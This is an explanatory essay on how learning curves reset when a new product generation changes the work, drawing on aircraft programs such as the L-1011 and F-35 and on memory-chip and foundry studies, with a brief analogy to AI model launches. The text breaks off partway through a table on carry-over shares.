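# Learning-curve resets when a new product generation changes the task

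## What is a learning curve, and what does it mean for one to reset?

A learning curve describes how the cost of a product falls as its maker gains experience. Defects and accidents often fall in a similar way. Engineers first described the pattern in aircraft factories, and researchers later found it in shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors. A factory that has built a thousand airplanes of one model has learned a great deal about that model, but perhaps only part of that knowledge helps with the next. When a new design makes some of a producer's experience useless, the learning curve resets, partly or completely. The size of the reset affects how much a new airplane or reactor will cost and how safe it will be in its first years. AI developers now face the same question of how much experience carries over, because they release new models often and would like to rely on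 what they learned from the old ones.

### Wright's curve

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published the founding paper in 1936. Wright plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the graphs looked like straight lines, as Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime bomber production. A straight line on such scales corresponds to a simple formula:

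y = a·x^b

Here x is the number of the unit (the first airplane, the second, and so on), y is the labor or cost that goes into it, and a is the labor or cost of the first unit. The exponent b is negative and sets how fast y falls. Every time x doubles, y drops by the same percentage. That percentage is the learning rate, and it equals 1 − 2^b. For a learning rate of 20%, b is about −0.32, and an airplane that starts at 100,000 hours goes like this:

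| Unit | Labor hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 |
| 8 | 51,200 |

The hours needed to build each airplane fall fastest early in production. The second airplane takes 20,000 fewer hours than the first, while the sixteenth takes about 10,000 fewer than the eighth.

Wright's own figure was close to this. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, he found that labor hours for the Nth airframe varied with N^(−1/3), which works out to a learning rate of about 21%. Boeing learned faster with the B-17 bomber. Its Seattle plant used an average of 142,837 direct labor hours per airframe on the five it delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 per airframe in August 1944. Mishina's simplest fit to the wartime data gives a learning rate of 27.9%.

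Cost estimators usually call a 20% learning rate an "80% curve", named for the share of the cost that remains. The meaning of y also varies. Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025), in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, explain that Wright's y was the average cost of all units so far, while a 1940s study by J. R. Crawford applied the same formula to the cost of each unit. The table above follows Crawford. On Wright's reading, 51,200 hours would be the average for the first eight airplanes, and the eighth alone would take about 35,000.

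The curve may also reflect more than learning. Wright's explanations for falling cost included more proficient workers, set-up time spread over more units, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided the phrase "learning curve", and counts only one of his explanations as unambiguously organizational learning. The others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. It is rarely possible to separate the two statistically, because total output and the rate of output tend to rise together. In 68 US Air Force aircraft programs, Ahern and colleagues found that adding the production rate to the formula cut the typical prediction error by about 10% on average. A new model usually starts at a low production rate, so its first units may be expensive even if nobody has lost any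 knowledge.

Wright attached a condition to his curve that later users often dropped. His figures rest on "the assumption that no major changes will be introduced during construction" (quoted in Honious, Johnson and colleagues, 2016, *The Impact of Learning Curve Model Selection and Criteria for Cost Estimation*). In the same passage, he granted that changes are more or less inherent in a field moving as fast as aviation, so he expected this assumption to fail fairly often.

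### Generations, derivatives and resets

A product generation is a design that differs enough from its predecessor to change the work of building or operating it. Names and model numbers don't reliably identify generations. The B-17 went through nine official designations. Between the D and the E, Boeing enlarged the rear fuselage to fit more gunners and heavier guns. The E, F and G then differed mostly in added armament, and Boeing treated all three internally as one model. For factory workers, these three were one generation. The B-29, a newer and larger aircraft that the same plant began preparing to build in 1944, was another.

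A derivative design is a new version that a producer builds, or a regulator approves, as a modification of an existing design. The B-17G, for example, was a derivative. A derivative can change very little of the work or a lot of it, so knowing that a design is a derivative isn't enough to tell how much of the old experience still applies.

Experience here means past output that still improves present performance. Analysts usually measure it by counting the units already built, which is convenient but slightly misleading because the count can include units whose lessons are no longer useful. A reset is the loss of usable experience when a new product generation arrives. A complete reset puts the producer where a newcomer would start, while a partial reset leaves it with a fraction of its old experience, called the carry-over share, θ.

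Restarting the unit count in a spreadsheet differs from a reset, and confusing the two can be expensive. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) describes a real proposal for an aircraft pylon. One department had built 30 pylons with a learning rate of 16%, and another was about to build 400 more. The analyst gave the first new pylon the same hours as the last old one but relabeled it as unit 1, apparently to allow for lost learning. The estimate therefore included the rapid savings in hours from the early doublings in output a second time, and it came out at roughly half of what the production department expected.

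### Three reasons why costs jump at a new model

Suppose the maker of the airplane in the table has built 100 of them. The next one would take about 22,600 hours. Instead the factory switches to a new model, and the first one takes twice as long, about 45,300 hours.

Lost experience could explain this. In that case, the new airplane is no harder to build than the old one was at the start, but much of what the workers, planners and suppliers knew was about parts the new airplane doesn't have. The factory is back at about the twelfth unit on its old curve, as if it had built only 11 airplanes instead of 100.

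Or the new airplane could be harder to build, with more wiring, say, or tighter tolerances. In that case, *a* doubles from 100,000 hours to 200,000 even if the firm forgets nothing and all its experience carries over.

Another possible cause is forgetting, the decay of experience over time whether or not the product changes. If the factory stood idle for a year between the two models, people left and tools wore out, so it would have struggled to build the old airplane too.

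The first new airplane takes the same number of hours in all three cases, but later airplanes can help tell them apart. With the same 20% learning rate throughout, a factory that had only lost experience would need about 22,000 hours for its 100th new airplane, because it would be repeating the steep early part of the curve. A factory with a harder product would still need about 36,300 hours. Forgetting produces the same fast recovery as lost experience, so distinguishing those two requires looking at the length of the gap or at what happens when a factory resumes the old product after a break.

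A study of military aircraft programs by Honious and colleagues provides some evidence of this fast recovery in real factories. The design changed while production continued without a break, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. In all three programs they could analyze, hours fell faster after the change than before it. In one program, the change came in at unit 72 and the learning rate returned to its old value at unit 91. A partial loss of experience would produce this pattern, whereas a rise in *a* alone would leave the learning rate unchanged. Still, three programs is a small sample, and Honious and colleagues say that their results for the one they traced unit by unit do not generalize.

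A steep recovery is also not conclusive on its own. Johnstone gives the example of the Convair B-58, the first supersonic bomber, which introduced the widespread use of bonded honeycomb panels. The panels were hard to make and install, so the first unit was very expensive, but costs fell quickly as the factory solved the problems. The curve was steep even though the product really was harder to make. Forecasts are also rough, even when conditions are stable. Johnstone cites research from RAND, an American policy institute, in which predictions of later labor hours based on early production were off by about 25% in either direction. A modest jump at a new model could fall within that error.

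Forgetting is especially hard to see while production runs steadily. Honious and colleagues repeat a warning from the economist Lanier Benkard that the same data may fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting, or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. Another complication is negative transfer, the harm done by applying a lesson from the old product where it no longer holds. A worker might, for example, tighten a new fitting to the old torque. Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, point out that negative transfer can look like forgetting in the data if researchers do not control for it. The distinction matters because a worker who has forgotten needs a reminder of the old method, while one suffering from negative transfer needs to stop using it.

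### What a producer should do about each

If the problem is lost experience, the high cost of the first units is partly an investment. The producer can plan for costs to fall steeply, and can reduce the loss of experience beforehand by keeping parts and processes in common and moving experienced people to the new line. How much this helps depends on where the experience is. Johnstone reports that repetition by shop-floor workers accounts for only slightly more than 20% of total cost improvement. The rest comes from sources such as tooling, supervision, manufacturing methods and a steady supply of parts, so moving shop-floor workers to the new line may save less than a manager hopes.

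If the new product is harder to make, continued production will not bring its cost back to the old path. The producer has to simplify the design, charge more or drop the project. The worst mistake is probably to blame lost experience when the product is actually harder, because the firm then signs contracts at prices that assume costs will return to the old path.

If the problem is forgetting, what matters is the gap. The producer can keep the line running slowly, hold on to key staff, store the tools properly and write the methods down. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, teaches cost analysts a way to estimate the damage. The worked example in GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* concerns a six-month break and gives each kind of learning a weight and a loss:

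| Kind of learning | Weight | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30% | 51% |
| Supervisors | 20% | 19% |
| Continuity of production | 20% | 50% |
| Tooling | 15% | 5% |
| Methods | 15% | 7% |

The weighted loss is 30.9%. The analyst adds that penalty to the cost of the next unit, then finds the earlier unit on the curve that cost the same. If the factory had built 10 units before the break and had a 20% learning rate, it would restart near unit 5 instead of unit 11. The percentages are illustrative, but GAO says that the least learning is usually lost in methods, provided the firm has documented them.

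### Defects, accidents and exposure

The y in Wright's formula can measure things other than cost. Egelman and colleagues note that defects and waste per unit have followed the same curve, and other researchers have applied the idea to accidents. One airline study that Egelman and colleagues review found that organizations learn more from varied accidents than from similar ones.

A factory knows how many airplanes it built, so it can easily work out defects per airplane. For accidents, a raw count means little unless one also knows the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the accidents happened, such as flights or reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Suppose an old airplane model has had four accidents in two million flights and a new one has had one in 100,000. The new model has had fewer accidents, but its accident rate is five times as high.

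New designs are also hard to judge because they have flown so little. If a new airplane's true rate is one accident per million flights, there is about a 90% chance that its first 100,000 flights pass without an accident. An airplane five times as dangerous would still have about a 61% chance of the same clean record. The three explanations for a cost jump also apply to accidents. A new model may have a worse early record because its crews lack experience with it, because it is inherently more dangerous, or because the operator has let old skills decay.

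### AI model generations and launches

AI developers also work in generations. A developer trains a new model, usually with more computing power, new data or new training methods, and it can often do things the previous model could not. As with aircraft, a model counts as a new generation if it changes the work of testing, safeguarding or operating it, whatever its version number. A launch is the release of a model to users, together with the testing before it and the monitoring after it. Developers often publish a system card at launch, a report on the model's test results and safeguards. Copying a finished model costs very little, so the number of copies is a poor measure of experience. A better measure is past launches, including the tests developers ran, the failures they found and the fixes they tried. Exposure, which could be measured in conversations or completed tasks, also matters,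 because a model with a hundred million users will produce more harmful incidents than an obscure one with the same failure rate.

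## How much experience carries over from one aircraft model to the next?

The most detailed estimate of the carry-over share, θ, comes from the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built from 1970 to 1984. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the labor hours for each airplane. The program suits the question unusually well because Lockheed built two noticeably different versions in the same plants at the same time, and output varied between 4 and 42 airplanes a year. Most older data come from military programs, which usually build nearly identical airplanes at a steady rate, making carry-over and forgetting hard to measure.

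### The carry-over formula

Benkard starts from Wright's curve, with experience, E, in place of the unit number:

hours = a·E^b

E starts at 1, so a factory with no experience pays the full first-airplane cost.

Suppose the factory now introduces a new model. Some of the work is familiar and some is not, so each old airplane counts as only a fraction of a new one:

E_new = q_new + θ × q_old

The two q's are the numbers of new and old airplanes built so far. A θ of 0 is a complete reset.

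Benkard also lets experience decay. Each month the factory keeps a fraction δ of its experience and adds what it learned from that month's output:

E_new next month = δ × E_new this month + new airplanes built this month + θ × old airplanes built this month

The same rule applies in the other direction, so building the new model also adds to experience with the old one. Benkard tested whether carry-over was stronger in one direction, and the data did not support a difference.

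The effect of θ is easiest to see without decay. If a factory has built 100 airplanes of the old model, the first of which took 100,000 hours, and its learning rate is 20%, an airplane of that model now takes about 22,700 hours.

| θ | Usable experience | Hours for the first new airplane | Compared with an old airplane | New airplanes needed to get back to the old cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22,700 | the same | 0 |
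| 0.7 | 70 | 25,500 | 12% more | 30 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 38,100 | 68% more | 80 |
| 0 | none | 100,000 | 4.4 times as much | 100 |

A factory can lose 30% of its experience and need only 12% more labor for the first new airplane, because the learning curve is fairly flat by the hundredth airplane. The extra labor grows quickly as θ approaches zero, and it also depends on the learning rate. At a learning rate of about 35%, the same 30% loss (θ = 0.7) would raise the labor for the first new airplane by 25%.

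When the factory gets back to its old hours per airplane, it is still behind where it would have been without the switch. With θ at 0.7, it has 100 units of usable experience after building 30 new airplanes. If it had kept building the old model, it would have had 130, and its airplanes would have taken about 8% fewer hours.

Decay can remove as much experience as a redesign. Suppose the factory built its 100 old airplanes at a rate of five a month and kept 96% of its experience each month. After those 20 months, it would have about 70 airplanes' worth of experience left. With θ at 0.7, about 49 airplanes' worth would count toward the new model. If the factory then stood idle for a year before starting the new model, about 30 airplanes' worth would count.

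### What happened at Lockheed

Lockheed built 250 L-1011s, and Benkard used the 238 with complete records. The hours cover parts manufacture, assembly and flight tests at Lockheed's California plants, but not the wings and other large sections from subcontractors. About 80% of the airplanes were the -1, -100 and -200 models, which Benkard grouped together because they had the same fuselage. The other 20% were the -500, a derivative design that entered production in 1978 with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors, and a different cargo compartment and galley.

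At first the hours needed to build each airplane followed an ordinary learning curve, falling to a low of 226,000 at the 112th airplane, in the fifth year of production. That was about a sixth of what the first airplane had taken. The hours then rose, with a late peak at the 181st airplane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve with a 30% learning rate fits the first 112 airplanes closely. The best-fitting ordinary curve for the whole run has a learning rate of only 18% and does not reproduce the rise.

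Once Benkard allowed for both forgetting and incomplete carry-over, the formula tracked both the fall and the rise in labor per aircraft. He estimated carry-over between models (θ) at 0.70 and monthly retention of experience (δ) at 0.96. At that rate, a factory keeps only 61% of its experience over a year (0.96^12), so Lockheed had to keep building airplanes just to maintain its efficiency. The learning rate was about 36%, which looks high partly because it refers to a doubling of retained experience, and that is harder to achieve than a doubling of the total number built. These estimates imply that the first -500 took about 25% more labor than another -1 would have.

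Benkard attributes the company's 39% yearly loss of experience to workers leaving or changing jobs, which can happen even if no individual forgets anything. A union contract made this worse by letting senior workers move up into vacancies and displace junior workers during layoffs. A single vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, and the company had to retrain people for their new positions.

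Forgetting and incomplete carry-over both raise hours, but their timing differs. Hours on the L-1011 started to rise years before the -500 appeared, so the new model can't have started the rise. It probably began because output had slumped and old experience was fading. Incomplete carry-over produces a gap between two models that the same factory is building at the same time. When the first -500 entered production, Lockheed's experience with it was θ times its experience with the -1, however much had already decayed, so forgetting cancels out of the initial gap. The hours for the two models converged as Lockheed built more -500s, as expected if carry-over was incomplete. If the -500 had simply been harder to build, the gap would have lasted.

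The hours for each -500 increased for about two years, although the number of models stayed the same and output was growing. Benkard also considered whether building two models at once raised the hours in itself, but that would have produced a single jump in 1978, followed by normal improvement. A strike in late 1977 doesn't explain the increase either, since production was already very slow then and the later peak came more than two years afterward.

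Assuming that all experience carries over from one model to the next would make forgetting look worse than it was. Under that assumption, Benkard's estimate of δ drops from 0.960 to 0.952, which would mean that 55% of experience survives a year instead of 61%. Forgetting and carry-over have to be estimated together, because some of the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other.

For the program as a whole, the pace of production mattered more than the redesign. Benkard used the formula to simulate other schedules. At a steady 20 airplanes a year, building a single model throughout would have cut the average from about 385,000 hours per airplane to 374,000, or 3%. Doubling the pace to 40 a year would have cut it by another 13%, because the factory would have lost less of its experience between airplanes.

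### How far to trust the 0.7

θ is the least stable of Benkard's estimates. Its standard error is 0.07, so the 95% range runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. With the same learning rate, that means the first -500 could have taken anywhere from 12% to 44% more labor than a -1. When Benkard adds oil prices to the equation, θ rises to 0.79, and with wages and aluminum prices it is 0.77. With an allowance for the cost of building two models at once, θ is 0.73, but its standard error grows to 0.17 and the data no longer rule out complete carry-over.

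This instability is understandable because Lockheed introduced the -500 only once and began building two models at the same time, so the data contain only one event from which to separate the two effects. The estimate of δ draws on 14 years of rising and falling output and stays between 0.946 and 0.960 in all these versions.

The estimate also assumes that a is the same for both models in Benkard's equation, which the data can test only indirectly. The -500 was shorter and had fewer doors, so it may have been slightly easier to build, in which case the true θ would be lower than 0.7. If the new cargo compartment and galley instead made it harder to build, the true θ would be higher.

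Benkard treats 0.7 as an upper bound on how much experience carries over between separate aircraft programs. The -1 and the -500 were versions of one airliner, and the same workforce built them in the same plants. A completely new airliner would presumably share fewer tasks with the old one. That inference is reasonable, but the data cover only one program and can't confirm it. Benkard adds that new programs usually start with very high labor hours and then improve fast, as one would expect if little experience carried over. But a harder product can produce the same pattern, as with the B-58 bomber.

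### Why hours seem to fall faster after a design change

The US Air Force study by Honious and colleagues can be used to check Benkard's account against other aircraft. It found that hours fell faster after a design change than before it. The study began with four programs, covering fighters, cargo aircraft and unmanned aircraft. Each program had to have introduced at least one major design change during steady production and built all its aircraft on the same line. Honious and colleagues then dropped one program and part of another, because graphs of the hours showed that a learning curve described them poorly.

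For the rest, they fitted a separate curve before and after each change. In all but one comparison, the typical hours before and after the change differed by more than chance would explain. When they used the old curve to predict hours for the next batch of aircraft, the prediction was off by at least 20,000 hours and was usually too low.

Honious and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer learns faster after a change. But the steeper curve could come from the way analysts number the airplanes. Take the factory with 100 old airplanes, a 20% learning rate and a θ of 0.7. Counting itself, the first new airplane stands at position 71 on the old curve. Hours fall by 20% when that position doubles to 142, which happens at the 72nd new airplane. An analyst who compares these two airplanes will find a different learning rate under each numbering:

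| Numbering | First new airplane | 72nd new airplane | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By usable experience | 71 | 142 | 20% |
| By running count of all airplanes | 101 | 172 | 25% |
| From 1 again at the new model | 1 | 72 | under 4% |

The hours are identical in every row. The running count still includes the 30 lost units, so hours seem to fall by 20% with much less than a doubling of output. With a θ of 0.2, the same calculation gives an apparent learning rate of about 56%. Honious and colleagues identify aircraft by their running numbers. If they also fitted their curves to those numbers, a partial reset would make the curves steeper without changing the underlying learning rate.

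The learning rate in the program traced unit by unit fits this account less well. It was about 37% before the change and returned to that level within 19 aircraft. If the factory had lost 30% of its experience across the whole airplane, the apparent learning rate would still have been around 45% at that point. The quick return suggests a smaller loss, or one confined to a few parts that the workers soon mastered.

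Production rates could also have contributed, since Honious and colleagues did not adjust for them. Ahern and colleagues explain that savings from a higher rate affect the batch in production and do not carry over to the next. Another reason for caution is that the Air Force Institute of Technology lists Honious's thesis on the same question, *An Analysis of the Impact of Configuration Changes to the Learning Curve*, as withdrawn. It gives no reason, so the withdrawal need not mean that the results were wrong.

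The numbering problem affects contract prices. After a design change, a manufacturer typically proposes a price by starting at the new cost level and applying its old, flatter slope. Honious and colleagues point out that the buyer will pay too much for the later aircraft, because the hours will fall faster than the proposal assumes.

### The F-35's three versions

Lockheed Martin assembles three versions of the F-35 fighter, the A, B and C, on the same line in Fort Worth. In *Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry*, Bongers (2017) asked whether this slows learning, and compared the F-35A with two other American fighters, the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and the F-22A Raptor. The price of the F-35A fell by about 9% with each doubling of output, compared with about 14% for each of the other two.

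Bongers attributes the difference to the mix of versions and cites similar evidence from the DC-9 and MD-80 airliners. The two shared a fuselage cross-section but had different wings and electronics, and building both on one line sharply raised the cost of the DC-9.

Benkard's formula gives some reason to doubt this explanation for the F-35. If a factory builds several versions in constant proportions, its usable experience with each version still doubles whenever output doubles. Incomplete carry-over therefore makes every airplane more expensive but doesn't change the rate at which the cost falls. For an even mix of -1s and -500s, Benkard calculates that each airplane would take about 11% more labor than on a single-model line. A lower learning rate would need another cause, such as a changing mix of versions or repeated design changes.

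The 9% figure is also fragile. Bongers used prices because labor hours were not available, and the F-35A data cover only 108 aircraft in annual batches. The count excludes the B and C versions and the aircraft that went to other countries. Allowing for forgetting substantially raises both learning rates, to about 15% for the F-35A and about 30% for the Super Hornet, though learning still looks slower on the F-35A. When Bongers controls for both time and the production rate, the F-35A estimate has the wrong sign, implying that experience raised the price.

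The F-35A was also still at an early stage in 2014, when its data end. The data for the other two fighters cover much longer production runs or nearly the whole program. Johnstone, who estimates F-35 production costs at Lockheed Martin, describes a common pattern in which hours fall slowly during development, quickly in early production, and slowly again once the design has matured. Some of the difference in learning rates may therefore reflect the stage of production.

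We can learn more about new generations by comparing the other two fighters, the F-22A and the Super Hornet. The F-22A was more advanced and its first units cost far more, but its price fell at about the same rate. The newer technology seems to have raised the learning curve's starting cost, a, without changing its slope, b, much.

### How cost estimators give credit for old experience

An estimator has to price a new model before the factory has built any, so there are no hours from which to calculate θ. One traditional approach is to assume a complete reset. Smith (1988), in *Cost Improvement Analysis*, an Air Force course text, teaches that the first unit of a new model will behave like unit one of a new production run. That may be nearly true for an entirely new airplane, but it would greatly overstate the loss of experience for a derivative such as the L-1011-500.

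The Stanford-B curve gives partial credit. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, writes it as

Y = a(B + x)^b

Here Y is the labor for new unit x, and B is the number of equivalent units of experience that the factory brings from similar products. This is essentially the carry-over formula without decay, with B equal to θ × q_old. For 100 old airplanes and a θ of 0.7, B is 70. The parameter a is the labor the first new unit would have required if the factory had no earlier experience, so it equals the actual first-unit labor only when B is zero.

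B is hard to choose. Colasuonno quotes one author who reported that the Stanford Research Institute, which developed the curve, had stopped using it because correct values of B were too hard to find for current programs. Another wrote that the curve fits few real data sets better than an ordinary learning curve does.

If the factory has already built a few changed units, the estimator can look for the earlier unit that took the same number of hours, as in GAO's method for production breaks. In an example from Johnstone, a factory with a 15% learning rate has reached unit 150 when a disruption raises the hours per unit to 850. That matches unit 100 on the factory's old curve, so the estimator projects hours for the following units as though they were units 101, 102 and so on. The factory has in effect kept two-thirds of its experience. That example concerns a parts shortage, but estimators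 widely use the same method for design changes.

Some estimators then assume a steeper recovery, reasoning that the firm has solved these problems before. Johnstone warns that the steeper slope is usually arbitrary. The argument is also weaker for a redesign than for a production break, because a redesign creates some problems that the workers have not faced before.

Estimators can instead split the curve, treating the changed parts separately from the rest. Smith gives the example of a product with a 20% learning rate whose first unit took 1,000 hours. After 50 units, the factory replaces a component that accounted for 10% of the work with one that takes 150 hours the first time. The estimator takes 10% off the old curve and adds a new curve that starts at 150 hours. Units 51 to 75 then take about 7,790 hours in total, compared with about 6,610 if nothing had changed. Unit 51 takes 43% more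 hours than it would have without the change, and unit 75 takes 11% more.

Part of this extra work would remain even with equal experience. The old component took 100 hours the first time, so the new one inherently takes 50% more work. Splitting the curve therefore separates the effect of a harder product from the effect of lost experience, which a single θ for the whole airplane can't do.

A design change can also affect familiar work. *Trouble With the Curve* (Johnstone, 2023) describes a change that adds two antennas, removes another and moves existing cables. An estimator who adds and subtracts the hours for these tasks gets 60 hours for the new design, the same as for the old one. Johnstone argues that this estimate is too low because it leaves out the learning that the factory loses when the design changes.

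### Shared tasks and shared experience

Benkard interprets a θ of 0.7, naturally enough, as meaning that about 70% of the production tasks are common to both models. Curve splitting gives a much larger increase in hours for the same overlap. Suppose the factory that has built 100 old airplanes keeps 70% of the work unchanged and starts the other 30% from nothing. On the first new airplane, the unchanged work takes about 15,800 hours and the new work takes 30,000. The airplane takes about twice as long as an old one, whereas a θ of 0.7 implied an increase of only 12%. Under curve splitting, a 12% increase would mean that less than 4% of the work was completely new.

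The results differ because workers learn a task fastest at the beginning. A worker who has done a task 70 times is almost as quick as one who has done it 100 times, while a worker who has never done it is several times slower. Losing a little experience on every task therefore raises production cost much less than losing all of it on a few. Recovery also differs, even when the first new airplane is equally expensive. A factory with 30% new work gets back to its old cost after just under 50 airplanes, while one that had lost about 90% of its experience on every task would need almost 90.

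A carry-over share therefore can't be interpreted without the formula it comes from. Someone who measures the overlap in tasks and enters it as θ in Benkard's formula could badly underestimate the cost of the first few airplanes.

Measuring the overlap is difficult. Baker and Silver (1967), in *An Expansion of the Improvement Curve to Allow Its Use*, studied this problem in factories that build several models at once. They used one curve for the work common to two models, based on combined output, and a separate curve for the work unique to each model. Two models need three curves, three need up to seven, and four need up to fifteen. They were able to handle four models partly because many of the possible combinations involved little or no work.

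Analysts had estimated the overlap by counting engineering drawings or comparing airframe weights, but Baker and Silver found both methods unreliable. Changing 20% of the drawings need not change the labor by 20%, because a new drawing can make a part simpler or more complicated. Comparing weights can miss a large change, such as replacing the entire nose of a fighter with a new one that weighs the same.

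Baker and Silver used labor records instead. They combined nearly 100 accounts into 16 major components and estimated how much of the old work on each would disappear and how much new work would replace it. Even then, changes to one component affected others. A heavier landing gear needed a new curve, and so did part of the work on the fuselage, because the bulkhead that held the gear had to be thicker to take the extra load.

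## Does experience carry over between generations of chips and other process technologies?

Experience mostly reduces labor hours in an aircraft factory, while in a chip factory it mostly reduces the number of defective chips. A chip factory makes many copies of a chip at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, then tests them and discards the ones that don't work. The share that works is called the yield. As much as 90% of a memory chip's output can be defective early in the product's life, but under 10% is defective once the maker has enough experience, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). A wafer costs about the same to process whether its chips work or not, so raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by almost nine-tenths.

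A new process usually starts with more defects than the one it replaces. Its circuits are finer, so smaller flaws can ruin them, and it often has more steps. Losses compound across steps. If 99.9% of chips survive each of 500 steps, about 61% work at the end. If 99.5% survive each step, only 8% do. Engineers find the bad steps by running wafers through the line and tracing failures back to their source, and at the start they have traced few of them.

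A factory that makes the newest chips can therefore look worse than one that makes older chips. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) gives the yields that chip buyers reported for 2005 to 2008. All the orders from China had yields above 75%, but only 89% of the orders from Taiwan did. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this is because China mostly made older generations, while Taiwan made the newest.

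### Weak carry-over in memory chips

In the 1980s, many people in Washington and in the American chip industry believed that experience with one generation of memory chips lowered the cost of making the next. This mattered for trade policy because, if they were right, a temporary Japanese subsidy could have given Japan's firms a permanent lead.

Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience carries over between chip generations, using quarterly data on 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The data cover seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, from the 4K chip to the 16M. Each generation held four times as much as the one before. Their formula for experience resembles the carry-over formula for aircraft, but it leaves out decay and carries over experience only from the previous generation. It also counts part of what a firm's rivals have made.

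The firms' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model of competition, a firm's cost is

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

A firm with 18% of the market would have costs 10% below the price, which is its share divided by 1.8, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. This cost is what remains after subtracting the future savings the firm gets from making the chip. All firms sold at roughly the same price, so any difference in calculated cost between two firms in the same quarter comes entirely from their market shares.

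The learning rate averaged 20%, but the carry-over was mostly small:

| New chip | Previous chip | θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 16K | −0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| 64K | 16K | 0.313 | 0.195 |
| 256K | 64K | 0.000 | 0.0001 |
| 1M | 256K | 0.128 | 0.061 |
| 4M | 1M | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 16M | 4M | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Irwin and Klenow's abstract says that carry-over was marginally significant in only two of the seven cases, while Egelman and colleagues cite the same paper as finding statistically significant carry-over in five. Both descriptions come from the paper. Five estimates are statistically significant, but three of those are so small that all of a firm's old chips together would add almost nothing to its experience. The other two, for the 16K and 1M chips, are the ones the abstract counts. "Marginally" understates the 16K result, which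 is nearly four standard errors from zero. The 64K estimate is almost as large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The industry's history fits weak carry-over fairly well. Seven firms with no experience with the 16K chip entered the DRAM market with the 64K, and five left. Four more entered with the 256K.

The 1M result is less certain than it looks in the table. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience, the estimated learning rate for that chip dropped from 18% to about 1%. They used a model without carry-over for this test, but the drop still makes it hard to know how much of the fall in cost came from learning.

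A lot of useful knowledge could also carry over between generations even if θ is zero, because the equation has a separate starting cost for each generation. If every established chipmaker already knew how to run a clean factory, that knowledge would lower the starting cost without raising θ. The estimates only measure whether a firm's experience with old chips moved it further along the new learning curve.

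### Stronger carry-over in other chips

By contrast, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found "pervasive" learning between generations of EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off. Gruber suggested that this learning could explain why Intel led the EPROM market for several generations in a row.

*Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) examines which companies adopted a new chipmaking process. Companies with production experience in the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt the next, while experience with older generations made no detectable difference. This supports Irwin and Klenow's decision to count only one previous generation, although adoption is an indirect measure of whether experience carries over, since a company might adopt a process because it expects to be good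 at it or because it has the money and the customers.

The newest estimates concern foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. Goldberg and colleagues used 17,089 survey responses from those companies, covering 2004 to 2019 and about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought. They left out memory chips. The survey records only the country of each foundry, so they treated each country as one producer. Their preferred estimates give this formula:

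experience = own wafers in the same process + 0.18 × own wafers in other processes + 0.14 × other countries' wafers in the same process

The learning rate is 22%, meaning that costs fall by 22% each time experience doubles. Each wafer made with another process adds about as much experience as 0.18 of a wafer made with the new one. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.06 to 0.30, but even a small share can matter a lot to a company with a large output. Suppose a foundry has made a million wafers with other processes and then makes 100,000 with a new one. The earlier wafers count as 180,000, so it has 280,000 wafers' worth of experience. If neither company had learned from anyone else, the foundry's costs would be about 31% lower than those of a newcomer that had also made 100,000.

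The 0.18 applies equally to experience with every other process the foundry runs, older or newer, closely related or not, so it is not quite a carry-over share between generations. A foundry may well get much more than 0.18 from the process just before and much less from one ten years old.

### Five generations in one factory

Egelman and colleagues had much better data than any of these studies, but from only one factory. A US-owned company gave them ten years of weekly records, from 2001 to 2011, for its plant in a developing country. They also spent 19 days there, interviewed managers, engineers and trainers, and worked briefly on the line. They describe the products only as high-technology hardware components, so the plant may not have made chips.

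The plant's main product went through five generations and made up 86% of its output. Each generation had new components and could do more, but the size, shape and use stayed similar. The plant kept making the old versions after the new ones arrived. The other 14% consisted of 14 product types that relied on the same scientific principles but differed greatly in size and purpose.

Egelman and colleagues estimated how weekly output depended on experience, the number of workers and the mix of products. A doubling of experience raised output by 22% with the same workforce. To measure how evenly the plant divided its work among the five generations, they used an index:

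G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

Each s is one generation's share of the main product's output. G is 0 if the plant makes only one generation, 0.5 if it splits its output equally between two, and 0.75 if equally among four. Over the decade, G rose from 0 to 0.75. The estimates imply that this increase raised output by 43%, with the same workers and the same total experience.

That is surprising, because incomplete carry-over should make a mixed line less efficient, as Benkard calculated for the L-1011. The benefit didn't come from variety in general, either. The plant also made thousands of versions customized for particular buyers, and a 1% increase in custom versions per unit of the main product cut output by about 0.2%.

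Part of the explanation is that experience moved from older generations to newer ones. Egelman and colleagues estimated a separate carry-over share for a new product's first year and for the time after it:

| Direction | Carry-over share | Standard error |
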